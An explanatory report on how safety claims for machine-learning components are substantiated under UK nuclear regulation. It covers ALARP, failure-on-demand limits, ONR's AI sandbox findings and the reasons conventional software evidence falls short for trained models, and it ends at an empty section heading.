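# Substantiating safety claims for AI in nuclear power and other safety-critical industries

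## What it takes to substantiate a safety claim

Substantiating a safety claim means supporting it with enough evidence for a competent, independent assessor to accept it. Organisations that run nuclear plants or build aircraft, vehicles and medical devices have to do this before anyone relies on a system whose failure could injure people. Engineers have spent decades working out what evidence is needed for valves, relays and ordinary software. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question again when a system contains a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. UK nuclear regulation is a good case to study because the regulator publishes in detail what its inspectors expect an operator to show.

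One example of a safety claim is "this system finds at least 90% of serious weld defects". Welds hold a plant's pipes and vessels together, and inspectors scan them for cracks. The figure is invented, but the use is realistic. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK nuclear regulator, lists detecting anomalies in inspection data among the possible nuclear applications of AI.

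An assessor of this claim needs to know what counts as a serious defect, and which welds and scanning equipment the 90% covers. Someone must also have established where the real defects were, so that the system's results can be checked against them. The score means much less if the developers chose the test welds themselves, tuned the system on the same images, or tested an earlier version of the software. A plant where a human inspector also reads every scan can tolerate missed defects that would be dangerous elsewhere, so even a well-supported 90% would settle only part of the safety question. An earlier ONR report by Adelard, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), makes the general point that a system can meet its specification exactly and still cause an accident.

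### Who makes the claim and who tests it

The duty holder is the organisation legally responsible for safety. On a British nuclear site this is the licensee, the company that holds a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) gives the licensee prime responsibility for safety, which it cannot delegate. The claim that counts is the one the licensee makes about its own plant, rather than a vendor's advertised detection rate of, say, 90%.

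The licensee must understand what it buys. ONR calls this being an "intelligent customer", which means being able to specify work, supervise it and judge the result. In a 2021 report for ONR, Adelard found that a licensee could meet this duty while using a "black box", a component whose inner workings nobody can follow. Adelard was less sure that a black box is compatible with the broader principle that duty holders must understand the hazards on their sites, and it asked ONR to clarify what understanding would mean for such a component.

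Licence Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an operation is acceptably safe. The licensee writes and owns it. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR said it wanted safety cases to return to their original purpose as working tools for running a plant, rather than paperwork that exists mainly to satisfy the regulator.

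ONR's inspectors then test the case by sampling parts of it, and they look harder where the hazard is high or the technology is new. On the duty holder's behalf, independent assessors who had no part in the design examine the product and the supplier's tests. Regulators and companies may also convene an expert panel for unfamiliar technology, for example in a regulatory sandbox, a structured exercise that examines a proposed use before any formal application. ONR supported research into a sandbox for AI in 2023. A court may ultimately decide a dispute over legal compliance.

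### Goal-setting rules and ALARP

A prescriptive safety duty, such as a numerical limit on radiation dose, fixes the result or the method. A goal-setting duty states an aim, usually with some test of reasonableness, and lets the duty holder choose the means. British law contains both, but the UK government's *Application of ALARP and BAT in nuclear industry* describes the central duties to reduce risk as "non-prescriptive and goal setting". A licensee can therefore propose a learned component without waiting for Parliament to write rules about neural networks, but it has no official checklist it could complete to prove the component safe.

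The law requires duty holders to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and ONR applies the same test to both phrases. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. In the passage that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) quotes in its guidance, the court weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The duty holder may stop only when the sacrifice needed to reduce the risk further is grossly disproportionate to that risk. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* reduces the test to two questions: what more could the duty holder do, and why should it not do it? Whether the duty holder can afford the measure is irrelevant.

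Suppose that a second human reading of every weld scan would catch most of the defects that the AI system misses, but would add three days to a shutdown. A licensee would have trouble arguing that three days is grossly disproportionate for a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor core. The same argument might well succeed for a drain whose failure would harm nobody, even though the detection rate is the same.

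In familiar situations, licensees don't have to argue from first principles, because established controls, which ONR calls relevant good practice, normally reduce the risk enough. ONR treats such practice only as a starting point for a more detailed demonstration when the circumstances are novel. A licensee that proposes a learned component has less precedent to rely on and must demonstrate more itself.

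The ALARP test is itself under review, although the duty to produce an adequate safety case remains. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025) notes that the UK's highest court criticised the gross-disproportion test in 2011 as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", and reports that the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce made a recommendation relating to the test. In *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*, the UK government promised to complete all the Taskforce's reforms by the end of 2027. ONR is also revising its safety assessment principles, the framework its inspectors use, and its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) links the revision to the Taskforce's call to re-examine tolerable risk. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and the final text is expected in December, according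 to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

### Probability of failure on demand and integrity levels

A reactor protection system may sit idle for months and then have to shut the reactor down within moments. The reliability of a system like this is best expressed as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. A value of 1 in 10,000 means one expected failure in 10,000 demands. For equipment that works continuously, such as a control system, engineers use the number of dangerous failures per year instead.

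An integrity level is a grade of rigour. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and a higher level calls for more demanding methods of design and checking. In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR lines these levels up with its own three classes of nuclear equipment, where class 1 matters most to safety:

| Safety class | Probability of failure on demand | Rigour that ONR initially expects | Best claim that ONR will normally accept |
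|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 1 in 100 |

The rigour expected of static analysis, the examination of program code without running it, increases from class 3 to class 1. For a class 3 system, a design review may be enough. A class 2 system may also need an analysis of how control and data flow through the program. For class 1, ONR also expects formal inspections, tests at the boundaries of permitted values and a study of errors that could arise while the program runs.

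The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to any single computer-based safety system, however well built. ONR regards this as the best figure that current techniques can justify, though it allows that future methods might support a better one. ONR also wants high confidence in the figure, normally 95 to 99%. To support 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence by testing alone, a system would have to handle about 46,000 demands without a failure. A best estimate at 50% confidence would take about 7,000. Such an estimate may be acceptable in a plant-wide risk model, but not as proof that the system is good enough.

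The weld claim looks modest on this scale. If each serious defect counts as a demand, a system that finds 90% of them fails on one demand in ten, which is at the very edge of the lowest class. The claim would still need a proper justification if the system performed a safety function in the plant. Without one, ONR generally accepts claims of no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands for a computer-based system. It chose that threshold so that claims of 1 in 10 would clearly need justification.

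### Claims, arguments and evidence

A common way to lay out a safety case separates what its owner asserts from the reasons for believing it. ONR, in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), defined a claim as a statement that somebody can show to be true or false with appropriate confidence. Evidence is the set of facts that supports it. An argument explains why those facts are enough. For the weld system, the three boxes might hold the following:

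| Box | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system finds at least 90% of serious defects in a named type of weld, scanned with named equipment. |
| Argument | The test welds represent the plant's welds; the testers kept them from the developers; and the tested version is the one in use. The test result therefore applies to the plant. |
| Evidence | Records of how the testers chose the welds, the true defects they found by cutting the welds open, the system's answer for each weld, and the software version. |

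People tend to leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Without it, the duty holder has a claim and a test score but no stated reason why the score supports the claim. ONR said that evidence has no value until somebody links it to a claim. Laying out the claims, arguments and evidence early also exposes gaps, because unsupported claims are easy to see. In a real case, the structure has many layers. One of ONR's sample top-level claims is that it is safe to restart a reactor with its graphite in its current condition. Terms as loose as "safe" and "current condition" need more precise claims below them.

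ONR replaced the 2022 guide with a shorter one in June 2026, but in the draft of its new principles it still expects a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. It does not require a particular layout.

### The two-part test for nuclear software

Software needs special treatment because it fails from faults that were there all along, so every identical copy will fail on the same input. By contrast, a second pump gives real protection because pumps wear out more or less at random. Programs are also usually too complex to test with every combination of inputs. ONR therefore asks for two bodies of evidence, which it calls production excellence and independent confidence-building measures.

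Production excellence concerns how the supplier made the system. The duty holder must show that the developers followed current standards for safety software, worked under a proper quality management system and tested every function. People who did not write the specification or the design must check the finished system against the specification, and again once it is installed in the plant. Where the production process has weaknesses, the duty holder must compensate with further work that targets them.

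For the confidence-building measures, a team independent of the supplier analyses the final software, preferably with different tools, and reviews the design process and test programme. The team should work on the version the supplier delivers after all corrections. If it finds a significant number of faults, the duty holder must fix them, go back through the production process to look for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. ONR may ask less of one part if the other is strong, but both must be sound.

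Adelard's 2021 report for ONR found the relation between production excellence and the independent checks unclear. Each might be meant to establish on its own that the software is fit for purpose, so that agreement between them adds confidence. The independent team might instead be meant to challenge whatever looks weak in the supplier's case. Or production excellence might show only good workmanship, leaving the independent checks alone to show fitness. An assessor can often tolerate this ambiguity with conventional software, because both bodies of evidence can usually be obtained. It matters more for a learned component, which lacks a full specification to check against and makes decisions that nobody can trace by reading code.

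### How a learned component gets its behaviour

Most learned components that a nuclear plant might soon use would rely on machine learning, in which a program derives a model from examples. In supervised learning, each example is labeled with the right answer. Developers of the weld system would collect thousands of scans and have experts mark the defects. A training procedure would then adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers largely matched the experts', without anyone specifying what a crack looks like.

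The scans used for this adjustment are the training data. Developers often hold back some of them as validation data, to check progress during training. Test data should be completely separate, because a model can do well on images it has already seen and badly on new ones. Adelard explains that test data may also need a different mix from the training data to represent the items of concern. Serious cracks are rare in a well-kept plant, so a few hundred welds picked at random might contain none.

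A frozen model stops learning before it enters service. A continuously learning model keeps adjusting to the data it receives in use, which can help when conditions drift, for instance as scanning equipment ages. But the system in use soon differs from the one the assessors tested. Its duty holder would have to show that every change it could make to itself is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. A frozen model avoids that problem but doesn't adapt when conditions change.

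### Shown safe, shown unsafe, and not shown either way

Assessors can accept a claim, reject it, or find it unsubstantiated, and public discussion often confuses two of these findings. Suppose the weld system finds 99 of 100 serious defects in a fair test. A system with a true detection rate of only 90% would score that well about once in three thousand attempts, so the assessors have good reason to accept the claim. If it finds 60 of 100, they have good reason to reject it. But suppose the testers could obtain only ten welds with serious defects, and the system finds nine. The score is exactly 90%, but a system with a true rate of 70% would do at least as well about one time in seven. The claim may be true, but nobody has shown that it is, so it remains unsubstantiated.

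A safety claim is unsubstantiated when the evidence for it is inadequate, which does not mean that the plant is unsafe. A panel that could not confirm a claim has not necessarily found a danger, but a developer does not answer the panel by replying that nobody has found one. In law, the two findings have much the same immediate effect, because the licensee must produce an adequate case and has failed to do so either way. The remedies differ, since an unsafe system needs redesign or removal, while an unsubstantiated one may need only more test welds or a smaller claim. Under a rule from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, whose reference levels ONR reproduces in its guidance, an operator that cannot demonstrate the integrity of a computer-based protection system with high confidence must provide a different means of doing the same job.

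## What nuclear expert panels found they could not verify

In March 2022 ONR and the Advanced Nuclear Skills and Innovation Campus, part of the National Nuclear Laboratory, convened an expert panel on the regulation of AI. Nuclear companies wanted to know how regulators would treat the technology, and regulators had little established good practice to judge it against. The panel's work led to a pilot sandbox in 2022–23, and ONR ran another sandbox project in 2025–26. Participants in the pilot concluded that nobody could yet quantify the reliability of a learned component. In 2026 ONR reported that it found no fundamental reason why a new set of proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation.

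### How the 2022–23 pilot worked

ONR ran the sandbox with the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges. *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes it as the world's first in the nuclear industry. The panel decided early on that working through particular uses would achieve more than discussing AI in general. Members brought examples to their second meeting, scored them and picked two: AI that helps decide which plant structures need inspection, and AI that guides robot arms inside a glovebox, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material.

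Participants worked from mock safety cases, which Adelard drafted with money from an industry body. The top-level claim in each was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. To support it, a duty holder would have to show that it had defined the system's requirements well enough, that a system meeting them would be acceptable, and that the system meets them when it enters service and will continue to do so.

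The organisers had planned three workshops that would examine each case in increasing detail, a lighter version of how ONR assesses new reactor designs. The panel pointed out that serious problems might then not be found until near the end. So the organisers held a "sprint" workshop on the whole of each case to identify the hardest topics, then "deep dives" into four topics for each use. In the deep dives, participants asked what evidence a duty holder would need, whether the duty holder could probably get it, and whether the topic was a "show-stopper" under current regulation. Participants included regulators, licensees and specialists in AI, safety cases and human factors. Groups of about 15 worked best.

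The full panel met again between the sprint workshops and the deep dives. ONR's *Expert panel sessions explore use of AI in nuclear sector* records the panel's view that goal-setting regulation was a good framework for innovation. The difficulties arose when participants asked what evidence would satisfy the rules.

### AI that decides what to inspect

The structural-integrity example concerned finding defects in plant components before they fail. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, had about a 90% probability of finding a defect. The AI could act as an adviser that recommends items for inspection, or as a supervisor, in which case nobody would inspect the items it ruled out. Using it as a supervisor might reduce workers' radiation dose and free them to inspect other things, but a mistaken judgement would leave a defective component unexamined.

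Participants struggled to say how anyone would notice such a mistake. A plant could run the AI alongside a fixed model or a different AI and compare the results. They thought that even then, uncertainty about the system and its surroundings could make a failure hard to identify.

Participants also doubted that conservative assumptions would help. Engineers normally make these assumptions, which err on the side of safety, when they cannot measure a risk precisely. But an AI system's output combines the uncertainty in its inputs with the uncertainty in its interpretation of them. Participants thought the combined uncertainty would be difficult and perhaps impossible to calculate, which makes it hard to know whether an output errs on the safe side. Using the AI only for best estimates might help in daily operation but would do little for the safety case.

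The problem gets worse over time because components age, replacement hardware may handle numbers differently, and an organisation's tolerance of defects, for instance in reactor graphite, can change. The group noted that new data with a different level of noise can degrade an AI system's output. It advised that anyone who moves an existing model to a new phase of operation should assume the old training data is inadequate unless they can show otherwise.

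The group expected human experts to keep making the most significant decisions and to treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence. It suggested that a member of the engineering panel could represent the AI system in the discussion. Participants thought operators should start by distrusting the system and challenging its output. They recognised that this distrust might not last, since people tend to trust technology and an operator may eventually have to justify overruling it.

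In a separate workshop on plant data, the parties agreed that the permitted role of machine learning should depend on a component's safety significance. For components of low significance, it could inform automated processes. For those of the highest significance, ONR thought it difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument in a safety case, though it might help engineers understand how conservative their existing margins are.

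### The robotic glovebox

Technicians currently do the glovebox work by hand. The main hazards are a leak of radioactive material and harm to the operator. The original proposal was for AI to optimise a robot's movements, but participants found this too vague and too simple to learn much from. They replaced it with two modes of operation. In one, a person controls the robot's arms remotely while the AI applies resistance through the controls to prevent collisions. In the other, the AI carries out a whole task while a person supervises from a distance.

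One deep dive asked whether a duty holder could make a numerical claim for the AI component. The group did not think this was currently possible, and noted that earlier attempts to assign a safety integrity level to AI had failed. It also felt that reliability numbers could "drive the wrong behaviours". It did not say which behaviours, but a plausible worry is that designers would rely on the number and leave out other protection.

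Substantiating the software would also be hard, because it is complex and a supplier may not give the licensee access to the code. The group thought that a robot already in wide industrial use may have many hours of operation, and that this record might provide some evidence of production excellence where the reliability claim is low.

For autonomous operation, the most important change that participants identified was replacing the glovebox with a containment strong enough to withstand any force that the arm could exert in a fault. Engineers can calculate the containment's strength without knowing why the AI moved the arm. Other options were to limit the arm's force or to have conventional equipment check each movement.

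The group recommended freezing the AI's algorithms and controlling any modification. It thought continuously learning systems were unlikely to be justifiable in a safety role, although they might serve as an aid elsewhere. Such systems could also be hard to reconcile with ONR's guidance on two licence conditions, on plant modifications and on operating instructions. Even a frozen model might behave differently if a motor aged or the lighting changed, so the participants thought that some tests that suppliers normally run at the factory might have to take place in the plant. They suspected that the industry had no good practice yet for inspecting, maintaining and testing AI systems in service.

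### What the pilot concluded

ONR and the Environment Agency reported three findings that matter most for substantiation:

- On reliability figures, "it is currently not possible to put a numerical claim on an AI component".
- On the evidence as a whole, duty holders should assume that "it will not be possible to fully substantiate an AI system".
- Where failure or unintended behaviour could have significant consequences, the user should assume that it has happened, with the component's probability of failure "set to 1".

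The executive summary is milder and calls substantiating the reliability of AI systems "difficult".

Tests can measure how often a system is right, but a test score describes only the cases in the test, whereas a reliability claim covers the demands that the plant will make in future. The participants thought that rigorous testing was probably essential, but that it might not provide enough evidence for a reliability claim on its own. They did not conclude that AI components are unreliable. In the terms of the previous section, the refused numerical claim is unsubstantiated, but nobody has shown it to be false.

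Setting the probability of failure to 1 is likewise an assumption for the analysis, not a prediction that the component will always fail. Suppose an accident happens only if an AI system misses a hazard and a separate guard then fails, and the guard fails once in 1,000 demands. If the duty holder could claim that the AI fails once in 10 demands, and that the failures are independent, the combined probability of failure would be 1 in 10,000. With the AI's probability of failure set to 1, it is 1 in 1,000, and the duty holder must justify that figure from the guard alone.

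For the glovebox, the analyst must also assume that the AI does something harmful, such as driving the arm into the wall, and not just that it stops working. This is why there is interest in a wall that can withstand the impact.

A drawback of the assumption is that a component gets no credit for preventing accidents, even if it prevents many in practice. The assumption would also make an AI system that decides what not to inspect much less useful. If every such decision might be wrong, the plant must inspect the item anyway or show by other means that a defect would do no harm. The regulators presented the assumption as a reasonable degree of conservatism until someone develops techniques for assessing the uncertainty in AI.

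These findings are expert judgements about proposals. Nobody tested a glovebox robot or an inspection system, and neither mock case used evidence from a real plant. ONR and the Environment Agency stressed that two uses gave a narrow view of the field and that the findings were not formal regulatory positions. The findings still carry weight because licensees who wanted to use AI joined the discussions alongside their regulators. But the discussions did not prove that substantiation is always impossible.

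### The 2025–26 project

ONR ran its next sandbox project from September 2025 to March 2026, with government funding. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the participating regulators were the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. The proposals came from four duty holders: Rolls-Royce Submarines, the company building Hinkley Point C, Sellafield Limited and Nuclear Restoration Services. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy and the testing company TÜV SÜD also contributed, and the participants drew on methods from the car and medical industries.

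The project covered a much narrower class of AI than the pilot did. Every proposed system used a frozen model, trained on labelled examples to do a single task with images or video. ONR considered some of the usual difficulties smaller for such systems, partly because a person can more easily check whether a marked defect is there than check the varied output of a general-purpose generative model.

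One use case was reading weld radiographs, the X-ray or gamma-ray images that reveal flaws inside a weld. AI would sort the images, and a qualified radiographer would review every image flagged as showing a defect that needed action, but only a sample of those the AI had cleared. The developers set a numerical target for detecting defects, despite doubts raised in the pilot about numerical claims. ONR did not report that they had shown the AI could meet this target.

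The other use case was characterising nuclear waste. In one application, AI would analyse video of falling sludge samples, estimate how runny the sludge was and advise an operator how far to fill a storage container. In another, it would identify particular items visually, and a separate gamma detector would check their radioactivity.

The participants again held sprint workshops and deep dives based on mock safety cases. The duty holders supplied more detail than in the pilot about how people would use each system, but the participants could still test the reasoning better than the evidence. In its funding proposal, ONR had planned outline safety cases that focused on claims and arguments. The developers of the sludge system had not yet assembled their training data, so nobody could check a trained model's performance.

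ONR said that, from the limited information available in the sandbox, it found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approach would be incompatible with the existing regulatory framework. It added that whether the uses could be shown to meet safety and environmental requirements would depend on detailed design, the setting and the degree of assurance built into each system. The short timetable also limited the depth and breadth of the work, and the partners had only limited input into the final report. As with the pilot, the report is not a formal regulatory position.

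ONR went further when it announced the report, saying that the project had "demonstrated that a wider range of AI uses can be pursued safely" within the existing framework. The workshops don't support so strong a statement. Participants discussed more ambitious uses than industry first proposed and found no obstacle in principle, but demonstrating safety would have required working systems and evidence about them.

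### How both conclusions can be true

The same report includes ONR's summary of research that Adelard completed for it in 2026. According to ONR, research has so far not identified suitable ways to assure safety and security where failure of AI would have significant consequences. ONR was answering different questions from those behind the finding of no fundamental incompatibility, although the two conclusions seem to conflict.

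The finding of compatibility concerns the rules. These set goals, so a proposal rarely breaks a rule merely by containing a learned component. A proposal can therefore be compatible with the framework even though nobody yet knows how to gather the evidence its safety case would need.

The conclusions also differ on what needs to be assured. Adelard judged that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. It considered the difficulty of defining the expected behaviour and the limits of testing "effectively insurmountable" with present technology for all but the simplest applications. But it did not rule out AI in nuclear power. A licensee might still show that AI removes more risk than it adds, and that the remaining risk is tolerable and has been reduced as far as reasonably practicable. A weak claim about the AI component could be enough for this if the rest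 of the system can cope with the component's mistakes.

According to ONR's summary, the research found that operators could use AI successfully in a wide range of nuclear applications if they combined it with other technology. ONR also reported early indications that designing the whole system suitably might allow a duty holder to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications, but it named no completed safety case.

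The waste-sorting proposal fits this pattern. If the AI picks out the wrong item, a gamma detector with no learned component can still reveal an unexpected level of radioactivity. It is harder to catch the error when the AI wrongly clears a radiograph, because a radiographer may never look at it and the defect may stay hidden for years. The duty holder then needs either strong evidence about the AI or another layer of protection that does not depend on finding the defect.

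ONR acknowledged that machine learning did not play a significant role in some of the proposals, so other steps in the work partly made up for its failures. This may partly explain why ONR found no incompatibility. The finding is therefore weakest as a guide to uses in which safety would depend heavily on the AI, and the research found no suitable means of assurance for those uses.

### What regulators have agreed internationally

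In September 2024 ONR, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It contains high-level principles but no pass-or-fail test for systems. According to ONR's summary, the paper covers the use of existing engineering principles, human and organisational factors, system architecture, management over the system's life and documentation of the assurance case.

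The three regulators also sorted possible uses into a grid of four boxes, by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. ONR used the grid to guide its 2025–26 project, which was meant to help industry move gradually from low-autonomy, low-stakes uses towards the middle of the grid.

In a passage of the joint paper that Adelard reproduces, the regulators warn that some operators may second-guess everything an AI system does, while others may trust it completely and stop checking. An operator who stops checking is no longer an effective backup, so a licensee cannot assume that a human supervisor will catch the AI's mistakes and needs evidence about the supervisor as well. The regulators suggest training, protective barriers made of conventional software, and alarms for questionable performance.

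Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) builds on the four boxes. Besides autonomy and the impact of a failure, it considers whether anyone would notice the failure:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure is easy to detect** | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |
| **Failure is hard or impossible to detect** | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |

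A cracked weld that the AI has cleared belongs in the bottom row, since a wrong "no defect" looks exactly like a right one. A conventional risk assessment would also include how often each failure happens, but Adelard left frequency out because it may be hard to determine for an AI algorithm. The pilot had the same problem with numerical claims. Without frequency, the grid can rank proposals but cannot show that any of them is safe enough.

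Other international work was still at an early stage in spring 2026. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published general considerations for deploying AI in nuclear power, and ONR reported in April that the IAEA was preparing another technical document, on safety and security. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency had organised its first RegLab (an international version of the regulatory sandbox) on AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set out an AI strategic plan in 2023, before it joined the three-country paper.

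### Whether a regulator has accepted a learned component

None of this work shows that a nuclear regulator has accepted a learned component in a safety role. ONR said in April 2026 that there were "only limited examples" of AI in operational use in nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions. Those examples could include isolated cases of such a role, but ONR did not identify one. It also described good practice for AI in the sector as emerging and not yet validated by extensive use and regulatory scrutiny.

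The closest thing to a British timetable is a three-phase plan from the consultancy Adelard. In Phase 1, researchers identify the gaps and challenges. In Phase 2, regulators accept the first systems with AI components, but only for uses that need low integrity. More critical uses, such as control room systems, follow in Phase 3. In March 2026 Adelard judged that the industry was "still in the early stages of Phase 1". Its assessment is not a register of approvals, but it suggests that regulators had not yet begun to accept AI routinely, even in modest safety roles.

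The developers of the weld and waste systems must still go through the normal regulatory process. ONR has said that an independent regulatory team would make any formal decision about the systems. It plans to review their progress with its partners in early 2027.

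## Why evidence for ordinary software fails for a learned component

Engineers can support strong safety claims for ordinary software because each piece of evidence builds on the one before. They write down what the program must do, derive a design, write code that follows the design, review the code, remove the faults they find and test the result. When they correct a fault later, they can usually work out which parts of the program the correction affects. For a learned component, each of these steps is either missing or provides only weak evidence.

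Suppose first that engineers built the weld system in the ordinary way, around a rule such as "report any dark line longer than 3 millimetres". An assessor could find the code that measures length and test the program with lines of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 millimetres. But the system would work badly, because scratches and shadows can also look like dark lines and some dangerous cracks are short and faint. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write a better rule.

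### Training data becomes the specification

The usual evidence for software assumes a complete specification, which gives the right output for every possible input. The developers of the weld system can specify that it must find serious defects, but to specify the right answer for every scan, they would need an exact rule for telling a crack from a harmless mark. Adelard points out that anyone who had such a rule could probably program it without AI.

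The developers instead supply example scans that experts have marked. In practice these scans are the specification, whatever the requirements document contains. If the experts tended to overlook faint cracks near the edge of a weld, the model will probably miss them too. If most of the scans of cracked welds came from one scanner, the model may respond to that scanner's image noise instead of the cracks. In a medical example from Adelard, a model meant to find anomalies in X-ray images learns to detect the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive cases.

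A duty holder can reduce the problem by writing requirements that testers can check. Adelard recommends stating the range of inputs and the acceptable level of performance, which may differ between types of error. The weld requirement could require better detection of large defects than of small ones, and allow more false alarms than missed cracks. The duty holder would also have to argue that the scans are relevant to the plant, that the labels are trustworthy and that there are enough examples, including scans from faulty equipment. But nobody can yet show that data with these qualities will produce a model that meets the requirement.

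### Design, review and fault removal

In a conventional project, engineers record which part of the design meets each requirement and which code implements it, so a reviewer who wants to know how the program treats faint lines can read the relevant code. A trained weld model might contain millions of numbers, called weights, which the training procedure adjusts together. None of them corresponds to a developer's decision about faint lines. Reviewers can examine the labels, the training program and the type of network, but they cannot work out from these what the model will do with a particular scan.

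The usual methods still work for the software around the model. Static analysis, for example, can show that the program running the network is free of certain run-time errors. Adelard's 2021 study for ONR cites researchers who found that one such error, an invalid number in a robotics system, could cause uncontrolled acceleration. But the model can still miss cracks even if the software around it works perfectly.

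Removing faults is harder without a design to trace. If the conventional program measured length in pixels instead of millimetres, a reviewer could find and correct the line responsible. When the learned model misses a crack, there may be no faulty part to find. Adelard considers the notion of a fault debatable for such a component, because nobody engineered the behaviour it has supposedly departed from. Developers can see that an answer is wrong, but they usually cannot tell how many other scans would produce the same error.

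### Systematic failures that people treat as random

A frozen model gives the same answer every time it processes the same scan, so its failures are systematic in principle, like those of any other software. To use that fact, an assessor would have to describe the scans on which the model fails, perhaps as "cracks under 2 millimetres long beside a bright reflection". Adelard regards this kind of systematic analysis as essentially impossible. Treating the failures as random is more practical, and the assessor can then say, for example, that the model misses one crack in ten among welds of a certain type.

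This way of speaking can mislead people about repeated checks. If the misses were random, scanning every weld twice would cut the miss rate from 10% to 1%. But a crack that the model misses once will probably look much the same in the second scan, so the rate might stay close to 10%.

Developers could train a second model on a different subset of the scans, or on the same scans in a different order. Adelard warns that the effect of these changes is unpredictable, and the two models would still share any mistakes in the requirements or labels.

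### Why test results do not carry over to untested cases

Testers cannot try every input to an ordinary program either. They choose values on both sides of each boundary in its rules, such as the 3-millimetre limit, and rely on the program to behave predictably between boundaries. If the code correctly reports lines of 3.1 and 30 millimetres, and a reviewer can see that it treats everything above the limit alike, nobody needs to test 10 millimetres.

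This reasoning fails for the weld model because the boundary between "defect" and "no defect" depends on thousands of pixels at once, and nobody knows where it is. Adelard also reports that AI algorithms have behaved badly on inputs far from the expected edge cases, so good results on two similar scans do not guarantee a good result on a third that lies between them.

Adversarial examples, the best-known sign of this fragility, are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gives the wrong answer. Adelard's 2021 study for ONR also shows a T-shirt that prevents a vision system from detecting its wearer. The study notes that some published attacks on images failed once the altered pixels were rounded to the whole numbers that image files use, although other researchers found a way to preserve the effect. Attacks of this type also need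 direct access to the model. But even without an attacker, the fragility limits what an assessor can infer from a test, because an ordinary change in a scan might also change the answer.

The test scans also need correct labels. To save effort, developers often split one labelled collection into training and test data, but both parts then share the collection's mistakes. If the experts missed faint cracks throughout, a model that also misses them will score well. Adelard therefore accepts such a test as evidence that the model fits the data, but not that it will behave as intended in the plant.

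### Why fixing one error can create others

When engineers correct a conventional program, they analyse which parts the change could affect and repeat the relevant tests. The weld model has no single line to correct. Its developers might retrain it with more scans of the cracks it misses, but retraining can alter any of the weights, which also help determine its answers for all other scans.

Suppose a model finds 92 of 100 test cracks. After retraining, it finds six of the eight it used to miss, but misses four it used to find. The total rises to 94, but the new model may be more dangerous than the old one if the four cracks it now misses are the deepest. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict how a modification will affect any but the simplest models, and thinks a correction is likely to introduce new errors.

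Even a change in the order of the training data can significantly affect the result. Adelard therefore expects any change to the data, the algorithm or the training process to require complete revalidation of the model. Repeated correction also makes the test less reliable. If developers keep adjusting the model until it does well on the same 100 cracks, the model may suit those cracks but be no better on others. They then need new test welds, which are expensive when serious cracks are rare.

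Despite these problems, retraining a model to correct known errors can be worthwhile. It may well produce a better model, and a full new test may show the improvement. But the duty holder must treat the retrained model as a new component and cannot rely on the evidence for the old one, whereas a small correction to ordinary software leaves most of the earlier evidence valid.

### What remains of the two-part nuclear test

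ONR asks for production excellence and independent confidence-building measures. Both parts lose much of their force when applied to the weld model.

Developers would normally show production excellence by following an accepted standard. In 2021 Adelard found that standards lagged behind the technology. For example, ISO 22737, a standard for low-speed automated driving, left out sensors based on machine learning and required only about five tests. Standards bodies have since published more, including a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC 5469. In 2026 Adelard still thought that good practice was hard to identify, because developers work by experiment and their methods change quickly.

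A better standard might not help much. Following a standard makes ordinary software more trustworthy largely because each stage of the work catches mistakes from earlier stages, and developers of a learned component often cannot catch mistakes this way. Adelard's 2021 study for ONR found the reasoning behind standards incomplete even for conventional software, because few theories connect the use of a particular technique with the reliability of the finished system. The experts who write standards rely partly on their experience of systems they have assessed, and they have much less experience with AI.

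The independent team also faces difficulties. ONR expects it to carry out a searching analysis of the final software, but the 2021 study raised the questions of which tools could analyse a learned component in this way, and how anyone could check a specification that exists only in the training data. For the weld system, the team could have other experts relabel a sample of scans and collect its own test welds. This would be worthwhile because it might reveal cracks that the first experts overlooked, but the team would still be testing the model from the outside.

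Both parts of the case would then depend mainly on test results. With ordinary software, an independent analysis of the code can partly compensate for weak testing by the supplier, because the two methods tend to miss different faults. Two sets of tests on the same kind of scan give less protection, even if different people run them.

### Narrow and frozen models

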